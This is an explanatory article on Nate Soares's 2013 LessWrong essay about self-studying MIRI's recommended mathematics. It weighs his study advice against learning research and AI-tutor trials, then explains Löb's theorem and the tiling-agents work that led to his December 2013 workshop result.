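# Nate Soares's "On learning difficult things" (2013) and teaching oneself MIRI's research mathematics

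## MIRI's course list and Soares's eighteen weeks of study, August to December 2013

*On learning difficult things* is a short essay about teaching oneself mathematics. Nate Soares, then a software engineer at Google, posted it on 11 November 2013, under the username So8res, on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. He was working alone through textbooks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of future AI, recommended to people who hoped to do research with it. The essay contains his notes from partway through, with advice such as finding a study partner and rereading whatever makes no sense. Readers liked it, and it has 217 points on GreaterWrong (2013), an alternative interface to LessWrong, where none of the posts listed around it has more than 26. People remember it mostly because of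 what Soares did next. He contributed to a research result at a MIRI workshop before the end of the year, became a full-time researcher at MIRI in April 2014, and took over as its executive director in June 2015.

### What MIRI wanted people to learn

In 2013, MIRI's staff did not think that good programmers could make advanced AI safe, because nobody yet knew what to program. They called the goal "Friendly AI", roughly an AI that could outthink people and would still act in their interest. Most of the open questions about it were philosophical. MIRI proposed to restate them as precise mathematical problems, inventing new mathematics if necessary, and to solve those problems before writing software.

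Self-reference shows why this seemed reasonable. An AI that rewrites its own code has to judge whether the new version will behave well, and the new version may reason at least as powerfully as the old one. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This limits an AI that needs a proof before it can trust a system as strong as itself, and better engineering cannot remove the limit.

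Some LessWrong readers doubted the plan. One thought that existing mathematics was already expressive enough for most problems, and that it was premature to talk of "new fundamental math" while the subject was still so confused. Another pointed to cryptography, the existing field closest to provable safety, as evidence that thousands of mathematician-years of work can produce little certainty. A third wanted much more psychology and neuroscience, since a theory of ideal reasoning is not enough to work out what humans value, whereas MIRI was betting that the formal part had to come first.

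Louie Helm of MIRI compiled the course list, with help from some interns, for people who asked what they should study. It covers 22 subjects, with recommended textbooks and pointers to university courses. It begins with cognitive science and the psychology of biased judgement, continues with discrete mathematics, linear algebra, set theory, logic, algorithms, several courses on probability, machine learning and more, and ends with incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory and category theory. Helm gave a reason for studying each subject, describing model theory, for instance, as a formal way to understand what "true" means. Together the subjects amount to roughly an undergraduate degree and part of a graduate one. Helm also used the list to recruit, asking anyone who already knew most of the material to get in touch, because MIRI rarely heard from such people. The list stayed in use until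 late 2014, when MIRI replaced it with a research guide by Soares.

### Where Soares started

Soares had once ruled out mathematics because political connections and economics seemed more useful for his work on better systems of government, which he had spent nine years thinking about privately, as he described in *On saving the world* (2014). After reading the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, he concluded that he had missed a bigger problem. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. He wrote that reading textbooks was easy to measure and "joyfully easy" compared with converting the world to strange political ideas.

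*The mechanics of my recent productivity*, which Soares posted in January 2014, is the fullest record of what followed. Usefully, it describes his background before his results. He had bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics, and had programmed professionally since 2008. Outside the computer science department he had taken only two university mathematics classes, multivariable calculus and real analysis, and he had never formally studied mathematical logic. But he had been two years ahead of his classmates in school mathematics and had won regional competitions. He knew algorithms and discrete mathematics well, had taught himself Haskell (a programming language with close ties to abstract mathematics) in 2008, and had dabbled in type theory and category theory.

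Soares already had experience with formal thinking. In his review of *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*, he warned that the book assumes knowledge of proof-writing, set theory and functional programming. When he later reached a textbook that covered computability, he already knew that half of the book and had planned to skim. His pace is therefore a poor guide to how quickly someone with only school mathematics and no programming would progress.

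### Seven textbooks

According to the January 2014 account, Soares studied seven textbooks between 11 August and 12 December and finished five. He began at the top of Helm's list with *Heuristics and Biases*, a collection of 42 psychology papers on systematic errors of judgement, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. In his review, he called the writing extremely dry and the contents mind-blowing. The review appeared in the first days of September, after the series' opening post, which is dated 1 September on GreaterWrong. That post was about *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which Soares had read in 2011 and which is not one of the seven textbooks.

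Soares next read *Cognitive Science* by José Luis Bermúdez, a survey of the mind as an information processor. In a review dated 9 September on GreaterWrong, he advised people not to read the book, which he found superficial and often confused. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, had been recommending it to beginners. He replied that MIRI would gladly change the list if somebody could name a better book. Soares later judged neither psychology book particularly relevant to MIRI's research, though he had found *Heuristics and Biases* personally useful.

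He then jumped to the last subject on the list, category theory, with Benjamin Pierce's *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*, an introduction of about 80 pages. Category theory describes mathematical structures purely through the arrows, or mappings, between them. His review is dated 19 September on GreaterWrong, ten days after the previous one. His review of Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory*, which builds functions, numbers and infinities out of sets, followed on 30 September.

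After a week off, Soares started *Model Theory* by Chang and Keisler, and his progress slowed. Model theory is the branch of logic that studies how formal sentences relate to the structures in which they are true. A reader commenting under one of his posts gave the example of the sentence "for every x there is a y such that y + y + y = x", which is true of the rational numbers and false of the integers, although both satisfy the same basic axioms for addition. In *Mental context for model theory*, Soares reported a decent grounding after three weeks but set the book aside a little less than halfway through. That post dates from 30 October, according to a link on GreaterWrong's copy of the Halmos review. In it he promised a later piece on struggling to learn something difficult alone, and he published "On learning difficult things" twelve days later.

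In the essay, Soares says he has "been going for about ten weeks". Ten weeks before 11 November is 2 September, when the reviews were just starting, so he was probably counting only the public part of the project. In January he gave his start date as 11 August, which makes it thirteen weeks. The longer figure is the better measure of how far along he was when he wrote the advice.

By then he was reading *Computability and Logic*, which goes from counting infinite sets to Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The book was not on Helm's list, but Muehlhauser had suggested it as a way into provability logic. Soares's review is undated, but he wrote that parts of the book would have helped "a month and a half ago", before *Model Theory*, which suggests late November. He thought the book was too easy for him and its chapter on provability logic was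 rushed, but he still urged MIRI to add it to the list as the place to begin. The seventh book, *The Logic of Provability*, covers that subject in full. Soares read half of it and did not review it. He also studied MIRI's own papers and wrote summaries of two. The second summary, a walkthrough of the tiling agents paper, is timestamped 03:23 UTC on 13 December on GreaterWrong, which was the evening of the 12th in Seattle, where he lived.

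Soares covered less in his eighteen weeks than the count of seven textbooks suggests. Two were on psychology, he left two others unfinished, and two of the three mathematics books he completed total about 180 pages. None of the seven teaches machine learning or probability theory. He still learned an impressive amount of logic for someone with a full-time job, but he did so by reading a narrow part of the course list and increasingly by choosing what MIRI was working on at the time.

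### Reading, exercises, reviews

Soares read, did the exercises, and wrote out the hard parts in his own words. If he couldn't solve an exercise, he left it and came back later. If he still couldn't solve it, he restated the whole problem, which located his confusion well enough for him to ask about it on the question site Mathematics Stack Exchange. He skipped exercises he considered tedious when he was sure of the material. He did the rest because, as he wrote in his category theory review, reading mathematics without doing it is like writing code without running it. He said the first five exercises in Pierce had cleared up a handful of misconceptions.

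When Soares finished a book, he started the next one immediately. He usually drafted the review the following Sunday, then edited it in the mornings and studied in the evenings until the review was ready to post.

In *Book Review: Naïve Set Theory* (So8res, 2013), Soares listed the book's 25 short chapters and stated two of the main theorems in a sentence each. He complained that the book, which Halmos wrote in 1960, felt dated and that its notation was inconsistent. He also objected that Halmos wrote proofs in English, without the symbols ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all"), and presented axioms as facts. Soares regarded axioms as tools for narrowing down what one is talking about.

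The last complaint rested on a misunderstanding. After Soares published it, a reader, Tyrrell McAllister, explained that published mathematics tends to avoid those symbols outside formal logic, and that "naive" in the title means that the book does not use a formal theory. Soares had not known this sense of the word. Someone who learns a field only from books can easily miss such a convention, because the insiders who write them take it for granted.

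Other people used the page for their own study. One, robot-dreams, had found the proof of Zorn's lemma the hardest part of Halmos and posted a sketch of it. The lemma concerns a partially ordered set, in which some elements may not be comparable. A chain is a subset whose elements are all comparable. If every chain has an upper bound in the set, the set has a maximal element, one with nothing above it. The proof uses the axiom of choice to define a function g that adds one element to any chain that can still grow and leaves a maximal chain unchanged. It then defines "towers", collections of chains that capture the idea of adding elements until no more will fit, and takes the smallest tower. If A is the union of all the chains in that tower, then g(A) = A. So A is a maximal chain, and any upper bound of A is a maximal element of the set. Years later another reader turned the sketch into flashcards.

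MIRI also benefited, because the kind of people it hoped to recruit were criticizing its course list. When Soares asked for a more modern book of similar length, a commenter suggested a 116-page one from 2002, and Muehlhauser said MIRI would look at it. Others pointed out that the list had nothing on game theory or causality, and Helm joined that discussion.

### Hours and costs

On a normal weekday Soares studied for an hour and a half in the morning, half an hour at lunch and three to four hours in the evening. On a weekend day he studied for 8 to 12 hours, on and off. He took roughly one weeknight and one weekend day off each week. This schedule adds up to between 30 and 38 hours a week, consistent with the 30 to 40 he reported. In November, while taking part in National Novel Writing Month, he studied only 5 to 15 hours a week.

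His total, slightly less than 500 hours, also holds up. The period lasted 123 days, or 17.6 weeks, of which November took 4.3.

| Part of the period | Weeks | Hours a week | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside November | 13.3 | 30–40 | 399–531 |
| November | 4.3 | 5–15 | 21–64 |
| Whole period | 17.6 | | 420–596 |

The midpoint is 508 hours, or about 473 without the week off in early October, and Soares's figure lies between the two. The numbers are therefore consistent with one another, but they are one person's recollection and so weaker evidence than a log. It is also unclear whether they count time at the desk or time spent concentrating. The difference matters because in the essay Soares guessed that he normally turned about 80% of his allotted time into study, but only 30 to 50% with *Model Theory*.

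The schedule was less of a change than it looks, since Soares had long spent the same hours on side projects, most of which he dropped. But the studying was more intense, and his work at Google suffered. In the January 2014 account he wrote that he had been exceeding expectations there and now merely met them, a fall from "exemplary" to "good". That was tolerable for a few months because he had started out above what the job required.

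He was also under far more stress than usual. He lost a little weight, twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep, and had days of mental exhaustion, typically just before a planned break. The weeks before the December workshop were particularly bad, because he was unsure how much he would need to know and feared making a fool of himself. He could not tell how much of the strain had built up over time and how much came from that worry and the novel. He tentatively thought that someone willing to live with the strain could keep up the pace for much longer, but he planned to slow down, partly for the sake of his work at Google.

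## What the essay advises, and the evidence for it

*On learning difficult things* gives five pieces of advice, which Soares presented as things that had surprised him. He warned that he knew few other people who taught themselves, so he couldn't tell how normal his experience was. His only evidence was his own experience, and much of the advice comes from the three weeks he spent on *Model Theory*, the first textbook in which he had finished a chapter and understood nothing. Readers raised some objections in the comments, and experiments on other learners are relevant to several of his points.

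### Study with a partner

Soares had expected a well-written textbook and an account on Mathematics Stack Exchange to get him through anything. But he lost hours to small slips, such as misremembering a concept from earlier in the book. His example is a misread disjunction (the logical "or"), which somebody looking over his shoulder could have corrected in ten seconds. Stack Exchange was a poor tool for this because he had to explain the whole context before he could ask anything, and he felt dumb asking. So he usually reread everything closely instead, which took even longer.

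A study partner can help without knowing more than the learner, as long as the two make different mistakes. If two people each misread one passage in twenty, independently of each other, they will both misread only one passage in four hundred. When only one of them misreads a passage, the other can correct the mistake. But mistakes are not always independent. Another programmer would probably have misunderstood Halmos's style as Soares did, so he needed someone from the field to correct that kind of error.

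Soares called studying with a partner his number one piece of advice, but admitted that he had not followed it because nobody around him had the time or patience to read along. His evidence is therefore the hours he lost studying alone. He could not say how many of them a partner would have saved, or how many the two would have spent waiting for each other. One reader described a simpler remedy for some of these delays. After half an hour of backtracking over a puzzling sentence, this reader would often move on and find the explanation in the next paragraph. Another pointed out that a partner is much easier to find when both people follow a fixed syllabus, which is an argument for lists like MIRI's.

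### AI tutors as study partners

A learner can now paste the page into a chatbot and ask what they have misread, without feeling dumb in front of other people. This removes both of Soares's complaints about Stack Exchange, but recent trials have had mixed results on whether it helps people learn.

The best-known positive result comes from a trial in Sierra Leone. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the 48 classrooms built lessons around Gemini, while the others taught as usual. Pupils who started out stronger gained more, which is mildly encouraging for someone like Soares. But the pupils used Gemini in pairs, in lessons that a teacher planned and summed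 up. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of having a partner, which Soares lacked.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested an AI tutor that coaches pupils without giving them answers. Low-performing pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools had access to it alongside the practice site Khan Academy during their remedial mathematics sessions. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Khan Academy achieves without the AI, and they seldom opened the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way". Someone who spends evenings reading logic is the keen student he had in mind, so low use in a remedial class is weak evidence about that person.

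The worst result comes from the University of Maryland, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* by Liu, Sweet and colleagues. They randomly gave some of 30 instructors an AI assistant for their courses, which had a total of 2,379 undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, it lowered them by 0.29, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

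It is hard to blame this on tutoring. Bartanen (2026) pointed out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. For those users to account for the whole 0.29, they would have had to lose nearly two standard deviations each, on average, which is not believable. Either access did harm in some other way or the two groups of classes differed for other reasons. For self-study, the more useful finding is that about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Soares wanted that kind of feedback, from somebody who would look at his reasoning and find the mistake.

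Two other trials come closer to his situation. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave students, mostly aged 18 to 23, one hour with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or unrelated videos, then tested them without help on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. The AI group improved by about 6 percentage points more than the video group and did about as well as the group with human tutors. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students preparing for a paid exam from textbook material. Those with an AI tutor learned more and put no less effort into reading. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, when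 instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. So the Maryland result does not hold for university students in general.

None of these trials tested adults teaching themselves logic, and none compared an AI tutor with a study partner of equal knowledge. The closest test of Soares's problem, getting past a mistake, involved more than 6,000 middle-school pupils practising mathematics. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave some of them AI help, which made pupils more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. The gains a week later were only marginally significant. They appeared mainly on material the pupils had practised, and when the software also required several correct answers in a row.

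This hardly matters when the learner has misread a disjunction, since there is little to learn from the slip and the aim is to get back to the proof. An AI tutor can probably correct such slips well. It is less likely to replace a friend who notices a mistake the learner has missed, or who expects them to have read chapter three by Tuesday.

### Read a hard chapter three times

Soares needed about three passes through each chapter of *Model Theory*. On the first he looked up words and symbols and checked proofs one step at a time, and finished "believing the results, but not knowing them". On the second he understood what the theorems meant, though they still seemed like a random walk. On the third he worked out why anyone would want to state them. He knew he was making progress when the next chapter began to feel like a natural continuation.

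A small theorem from the same subject illustrates the difference. A *model* of a set of sentences is a structure in which all of them are true. The theorem is that if a set of sentences T has arbitrarily large finite models, it also has an infinite model. Pierce's *The Compactness Theorem* gives this as a consequence of compactness, a basic property of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"). Compactness means that if every finite subset of a set of sentences has a model, the whole set has one.

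The first pass covers the steps. For each number n, let Lₙ be a sentence that is true when there are at least n different things. For example, L₃ is "there are x, y and z such that x ≠ y, x ≠ z and y ≠ z".

1. Add all the sentences L₂, L₃, L₄ and so on to T.
2. Take any finite part of this larger set. It contains only finitely many of the L sentences, so one of them, say Lₖ, has the highest number.
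3. T has a finite model with at least k elements. Everything in the finite part is true in that model.
4. So every finite part has a model, and by compactness the whole set has one.
5. In that model every Lₙ is true, so it has more than any finite number of elements. It is an infinite model of T.

A reader can check all five steps and still not see the point. They can also get stuck as Soares did, by reading the "and" in L₃ as "or". The sentence is then true whenever there are at least two different things, and step 5 fails. The reader must also take compactness on trust or look it up. In lecture notes, Eastaugh (2012) traces it to Kurt Gödel, who derived it in 1930 from his completeness theorem (every consistent set of sentences has a model). A proof of a contradiction has finitely many lines, so it can use only finitely many sentences. If the whole set were inconsistent, some finite part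 of it would therefore be inconsistent too and could have no model.

On the second pass, the reader learns that first-order sentences cannot express "finite". A sentence can limit a structure to at most five elements, or at most a million, but no set of sentences is true in every finite structure and in no infinite one. For example, there are finite groups of every size, so any first-order sentences true of all finite groups are also true of some infinite group.

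On the third pass, the reader asks why anyone would state the theorem. Model theorists want to know how far formal sentences can pin down the thing they describe, and the theorem marks one limit. Its method of proof also works elsewhere. For example, one can start with every true sentence of arithmetic and add a new name c, with the sentences "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1" and so on. Any finite set of these sentences is true of the ordinary numbers if c is large enough, so by compactness some structure satisfies all of them and contains a number larger than every ordinary number. Even the complete list of arithmetical truths therefore fails to single out the ordinary numbers. At this stage a reader can also ask why a book presents its material in the order it does. Pierce remarks that a standard textbook by Wilfrid Hodges reaches compactness only in its sixth chapter, and recommends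 thinking about which results need it.

One reader of the essay objected that a book needing three readings is the wrong book. In this reader's experience, such material takes longer to learn, is understood less fluently, and is forgotten sooner, with the main constructions gone after a couple of years. The reader recommended choosing the easiest book that contains something one doesn't know well, and continuing this way until the hard book has become easy. The reader allowed exceptions, such as when there is a deadline or the material is needed only as preparation for something else. Another reader replied that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a book is too hard or merely takes effort.

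Soares partly agreed. He thought he should have read a logic textbook first, and wouldn't wish the experience on others. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity* he recommended *Naïve Set Theory*, then *Computability and Logic*, then the first two chapters of *Model Theory*. But he also thought the struggle had been an efficient way to learn model theory and strengthen his logic at the same time, and he found the logic textbook a "cakewalk" afterwards. That could mean he should have started with it, or that *Model Theory* had already taught him most of it. He reported high retention, which he had checked against other participants at the December workshop, but the workshop was only weeks later, so this doesn't answer an objection about what remains after two years. For most people the objector's order seems better, and Soares's own reading list follows it.

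Research on study techniques seems to count against rereading. Dunlosky and colleagues, in *Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques* (2013), reviewed ten techniques and gave rereading their lowest rating. They rated self-testing and spreading study over time highest. Donoghue and Hattie, in *A Meta-Analysis of Ten Learning Techniques* (2021), pooled 242 studies and again found those two the most effective. They warned that most of the studies measured factual learning, and that the results might not carry over to deeper understanding.

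In a typical rereading experiment, people reread a text they already understood and then try to recall it. Soares went back to chapters he had not understood, with a new question each time. His third pass, asking why a theorem is there, is closer to asking why a stated fact is true or explaining material to oneself, two techniques that Dunlosky and colleagues rated in the middle. Their low rating of rereading is therefore a good reason not to reread a chapter just to remember it, but not to abandon one that made no sense. As far as the major reviews show, no experiment has tested the three passes themselves.

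Another reader combined several passes with self-testing. On the first day they skimmed a chapter for terms and definitions, without trying to understand it all. On the second they put these into flashcard software that repeats each card at growing intervals. On the third they read the chapter properly and did the exercises. A textbook took about a month, so they read several in parallel. Their marks had improved, though they conceded that the flashcards alone might explain it. Alex Turner, who later tried Soares's path, also argued for this flashcard technique.

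### Expect fewer useful hours

With *Model Theory*, Soares spent much less of his allotted time studying than usual. By his estimates, the difference is large over a 35-hour week, the middle of the range he later reported.

| Share of time spent studying | Study in a 35-hour week | Time needed for one hour of study |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (usual) | 28 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 50% (*Model Theory*, best case) | 17.5 hours | 2 hours |
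| 30% (*Model Theory*, worst case) | 10.5 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Over three weeks, this comes to between 32 and 53 hours of real study out of the 105 set aside. The table relies on Soares's guesses at these rates, which he did not measure. Still, anyone who plans a hard book at the pace of an easy one will fall behind by a third to a half of the week, before allowing for second and third passes.

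Soares was unsure of the cause. He doubted it was the difficulty itself, because he tended to work harder when challenged. He suspected that either rewards came too slowly or his mind was exhausted. On some evenings he felt fully awake and kept reading, but could not follow simple proofs or parse sentences that were clear to him after a rest.

Readers recognised the state but gave different explanations for it. One could usually still study something else of similar difficulty, and thought the problem was boredom with the topic. Another only had to switch to a different textbook on the same subject, which suggested a temporary aversion to the book. A third thought people have several separate capacities, so someone who can't memorise any more that day can still reason or plan.

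When a reader asked where the lost time had gone, Soares described a reaction to difficulty rather than exhaustion. He would "eject" when he first saw a concept that would take work to untangle. Ideally he then stared into space or scribbled on a whiteboard, but often he read fiction or answered email until he could face the problem. This had happened more than usual with *Model Theory*, though he noted that he might just have had better fiction to read.

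These explanations call for different remedies, which a learner can easily try. If another book on the same subject goes well, the problem is the book. If only a different subject works, the problem is the topic, and if nothing works, it is time to stop for the day. Soares didn't report trying this, so we can't tell which explanation fits his own case.

### Explain the material in writing

Sometimes Soares reached the end of a chapter of *Model Theory* and could not do the problems. Rereading helped, and so did writing long explanations of model theory in a text file. He sketched the proofs in his own words, explained the notation, and tried to give a reason for each idea. This often turned problems from "unapproachable" to "easy" in one go.

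It probably works because following a proof takes less understanding than producing one. Someone can read step 2 of the proof above and accept it without knowing why some Lₖ has the highest number, but to write the proof they have to give the reason, and if they can't, they learn what they haven't understood.

This advice has the best experimental support of the five. Chi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), asked 14 eighth-grade pupils to explain each line of a passage about blood circulation, while 10 others read the same passage twice. The pupils who explained learned more. The experiment was tiny, but it directly compared Soares's fourth piece of advice with the plain version of his second. Bisra and colleagues, in *Inducing Self-Explanation* (2018), later combined 69 such comparisons and found that learners prompted to explain had an average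 advantage of 0.55 standard deviations, which would take an average learner to about the 71st percentile. That is roughly twice the gain in Sierra Leone, although the tests and the learners differ too much for a strict comparison. In these studies an experimenter or a computer usually prompted the learners, whereas Soares had to prompt himself.

Simply condensing a text is less promising. Dunlosky and colleagues rated summarising as low as rereading, partly because many students need training before they can do it well. Soares found his summaries very helpful, especially those of research papers, but he was a practised writer, and his notes supplied reasons the book had left out. A reader who rewrote textbooks in condensed form also thought most of the benefit came from writing the notes rather than having them afterwards.

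No one corrects what a learner writes in a private text file. When Soares published *Mental context for model theory*, one reader complained that he never said what a model was, and he conceded that he had skimped on several definitions. Another reader warned against treating a structure as only a way of making sentences true or false. The rational numbers and the real numbers are different structures, but any first-order sentence that uses only addition and zero has the same truth value in both. A writer can hold that sort of misconception through pages of fluent explanation. Other people had to point it out, which is a reason to work with a partner, and Soares didn't have one.

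### Leave slack in the schedule

Soares considered himself good at avoiding stress, except when his schedule was full. That autumn he tried to make progress on at least two projects a day. Even when everything fitted into the day, he found that he couldn't push himself without feeling pressure. He concluded that deliberately doing less than one can "might be a good strategy for maximizing long-term output".

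One reader thought this point alone made the essay worth reading. They had become short-tempered over a couple of years without knowing why, then decided to plan at most a couple of things a week more than a week ahead. After about a week they felt better and were turning down things they had never much wanted to do. This was a short trial by one person, who reported on their mood, not their output.

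Soares's record is awkward evidence for the advice, because he got his results while ignoring it. The strain he reported in January supports the claim about stress, but it doesn't show that he would have learned more by doing less. He also kept more slack than the essay suggests. He went camping in September, spent four days with friends in Cape Cod in October, and played in a role-playing game every other week. He lived with two close friends, so he could find company at home after a whole day alone with a textbook.

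## From textbooks to a research result and a post at MIRI, 2013 to 2015

By December 2013 Soares was reading mainly to work on the problem of how an AI that rewrites itself can trust the new version. MIRI wanted that trust to hold through any number of rewrites, since one bad early rewrite could spoil everything after it. MIRI called agents that can approve successors like themselves *tiling agents*. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes them surprisingly hard to design.

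### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. T can express claims about its own proofs, because numbers can encode proofs. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P.

As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, proving the first claim is disastrous when P is false, because the system then proves P as well. One might otherwise expect a reliable system to prove the claim for every P, since it seems to mean only that the system's proofs are sound. Gödel's result about consistency follows if P is "0 = 1". The claim "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to T having no proof of 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1.

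The proof is short. Suppose T proves "if P is provable, then P".

1. Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. So is "L is provable", because T can check a proof mechanically. Together these give a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
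3. Combining this with the starting assumption, T proves "if L is provable, then P".
4. That is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
5. T can check that proof, so it proves "L is provable", and by step 3 it proves P.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and it is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The parent can inspect the successor's code and prove that it will take an action only if "this action is safe" is provable in T. To approve the successor, the parent must also prove that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a given action only if T already proves that action safe. The parent would have to check every possible action itself, and then it would hardly need the successor, which is useful because it can find actions that the parent could not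 have worked out.

### Three generations

The obvious remedy is to give the parent a stronger system. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA+1 is PA with added axioms that whatever PA proves is true, and PA+2 has the corresponding axioms for PA+1.

Suppose three generations of software control the pressure in a boiler. The grandparent uses PA+2, the parent PA+1 and the child PA. The grandparent knows that the parent will open a valve only if PA+1 proves that this is safe. PA+2 has an axiom that whatever PA+1 proves is true, so the grandparent can approve the parent without knowing which valves it will open. The parent can approve the child in the same way. But PA can't prove that whatever PA proves is true, so the child can approve only a successor that uses a weaker system.

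The child is also worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones according to fixed rules. The hydra always dies eventually, however the player plays. PA can prove this for hydras of any one height, but not for all heights at once, whereas PA+1 can. So the parent can prove that every hydra dies, but it cannot safely build a child that can prove it too.

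Starting with PA+1,000,000 only postpones the end by a million generations. Logicians can continue the numbering with infinite numbers called ordinals, but that doesn't help either, since every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps.

This limit prevents a real problem, so a designer should not simply remove it. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, explained why with a parable in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*. A mathematician bases her proof of a theorem on the fact that her advisor proved it. The advisor did the same with her own advisor, and so on without end, so nobody has ever actually proved the theorem. Löb's theorem rules this out, because each advisor must use a weaker system than the student and the chain has to stop somewhere. A tiling agent therefore needs enough trust to approve a successor, but not so much that every generation can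 leave the work to another.

### Fallenstein's monster

MIRI (2013) announced on 24 July that its December workshop would be about this "Löbian obstacle" and about probability in logic. Soares started his first textbook two and a half weeks later. The workshop ran from 14 to 20 December, with 13 participants according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Fallenstein explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the participants tried writing up their new results during the week and in the days after it. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists seven reports, including three by Fallenstein and one by Soares called "Fallenstein's Monster".

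Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had already found two partial ways around the obstacle in their paper on tiling agents. One was an endless sequence of theories, each able to prove the next one sound. These theories were consistent, but they proved the false statement that standard set theory contains a contradiction. The other, parametric polymorphism, added a number k whose value the agent doesn't know. If k is above zero and the system proves a statement about k, the agent may accept the statement with k reduced by one. A child's proof that an action is safe for k steps therefore lets the parent conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps. The designer can make k large enough for the agents to tile for as long as anyone wants.

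Fallenstein showed that mathematical strength still decreases in one formal version of this second method. The monster is a system that avoids that loss. It also includes a way to restrict the agent's goal, the formula that defines success, and the same device could make parametric polymorphism less restrictive. Soares later called the monster "hackish". He didn't say why, but he described another of Fallenstein's results from that week as "more elegant". That result needs only one extra axiom in each theory, and it clearly shows how a chain of agents can continue without running out of mathematical strength.

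Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, numbered the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each is PA plus one axiom. For T₅ the axiom is "if the number 5 does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then T₆ is consistent". PA can check mechanically that 5 does not encode such a proof, so T₅ proves that T₆ is consistent. The same argument works for every other number, provided set theory is consistent. But PA cannot prove that *no* number encodes a contradiction, because that would prove set theory consistent. So T₅ cannot go from proving T₆ consistent to proving the whole sequence consistent, including itself, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

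The argument that T₀ is consistent starts by supposing that set theory contains a contradiction, first encoded by, say, the number 5. The condition in T₅'s axiom would then be false, so T₅ would be no stronger than PA. T₄ would be PA plus the claim that PA is consistent, T₃ would add one more such claim, and so on up to T₀, which set theory can prove consistent. So set theory proves that if set theory is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were actually inconsistent, set theory could prove that too, since the proof of a contradiction can be checked, and would therefore prove its own consistency. Gödel showed that it can do this only if it is inconsistent. Anyone who accepts that set theory is consistent should therefore accept that T₀ is too.

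Each theory still proves the consistency of the next, which the next does not prove itself. But logicians usually measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and an ordinal can decrease only finitely many times. So after some generation the measure stays constant forever, which was not possible with the boiler controllers. Fallenstein conjectured that it never decreases at all, but hadn't had time to check.

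The method works only for certain goals, such as "do not destroy the world", if a computer could in principle check, for any given moment, that the world is still there. A goal of eventually achieving something does not qualify. Later work in logic suggests that this restriction is hard to remove. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, consider a stronger guarantee called 2-consistency, which also rules out proofs of certain false statements. No computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong theories that all have this property and each prove that the next has it.

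None of this produced a design for a real AI. Other researchers eventually tried agents that weigh probabilities instead of requiring proof. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to such agents, and they sketch some basic tiling results for them. The monster is best regarded as a small advance on a hard problem, using a method that some of the people who kept working on the problem later abandoned.

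### Which books mattered

Soares didn't say which book he used for which step, but his late-2014 research guide gives a good indication. In it, he recommends only the first two chapters of *Model Theory* for tiling agents, because MIRI's toy agents reasoned in first-order logic. He told a reader that the book was "rather brutal" and that an introductory logic text would teach the same material more easily. He had read nearly half of *Model Theory*, so much of his hardest work that autumn went beyond what the problem required.

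*Computability and Logic* covers Löb's theorem, and *The Logic of Provability* covers the calculus of "provable" used in the proof above. *Naïve Set Theory* was useful background because the new systems refer to set theory, though they need very little of it. The guide lists category theory as an optional tool. The two psychology books are not relevant. Three or four of the seven textbooks were therefore relevant, and Soares had finished only two of those.

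### From a two-day visit to executive director

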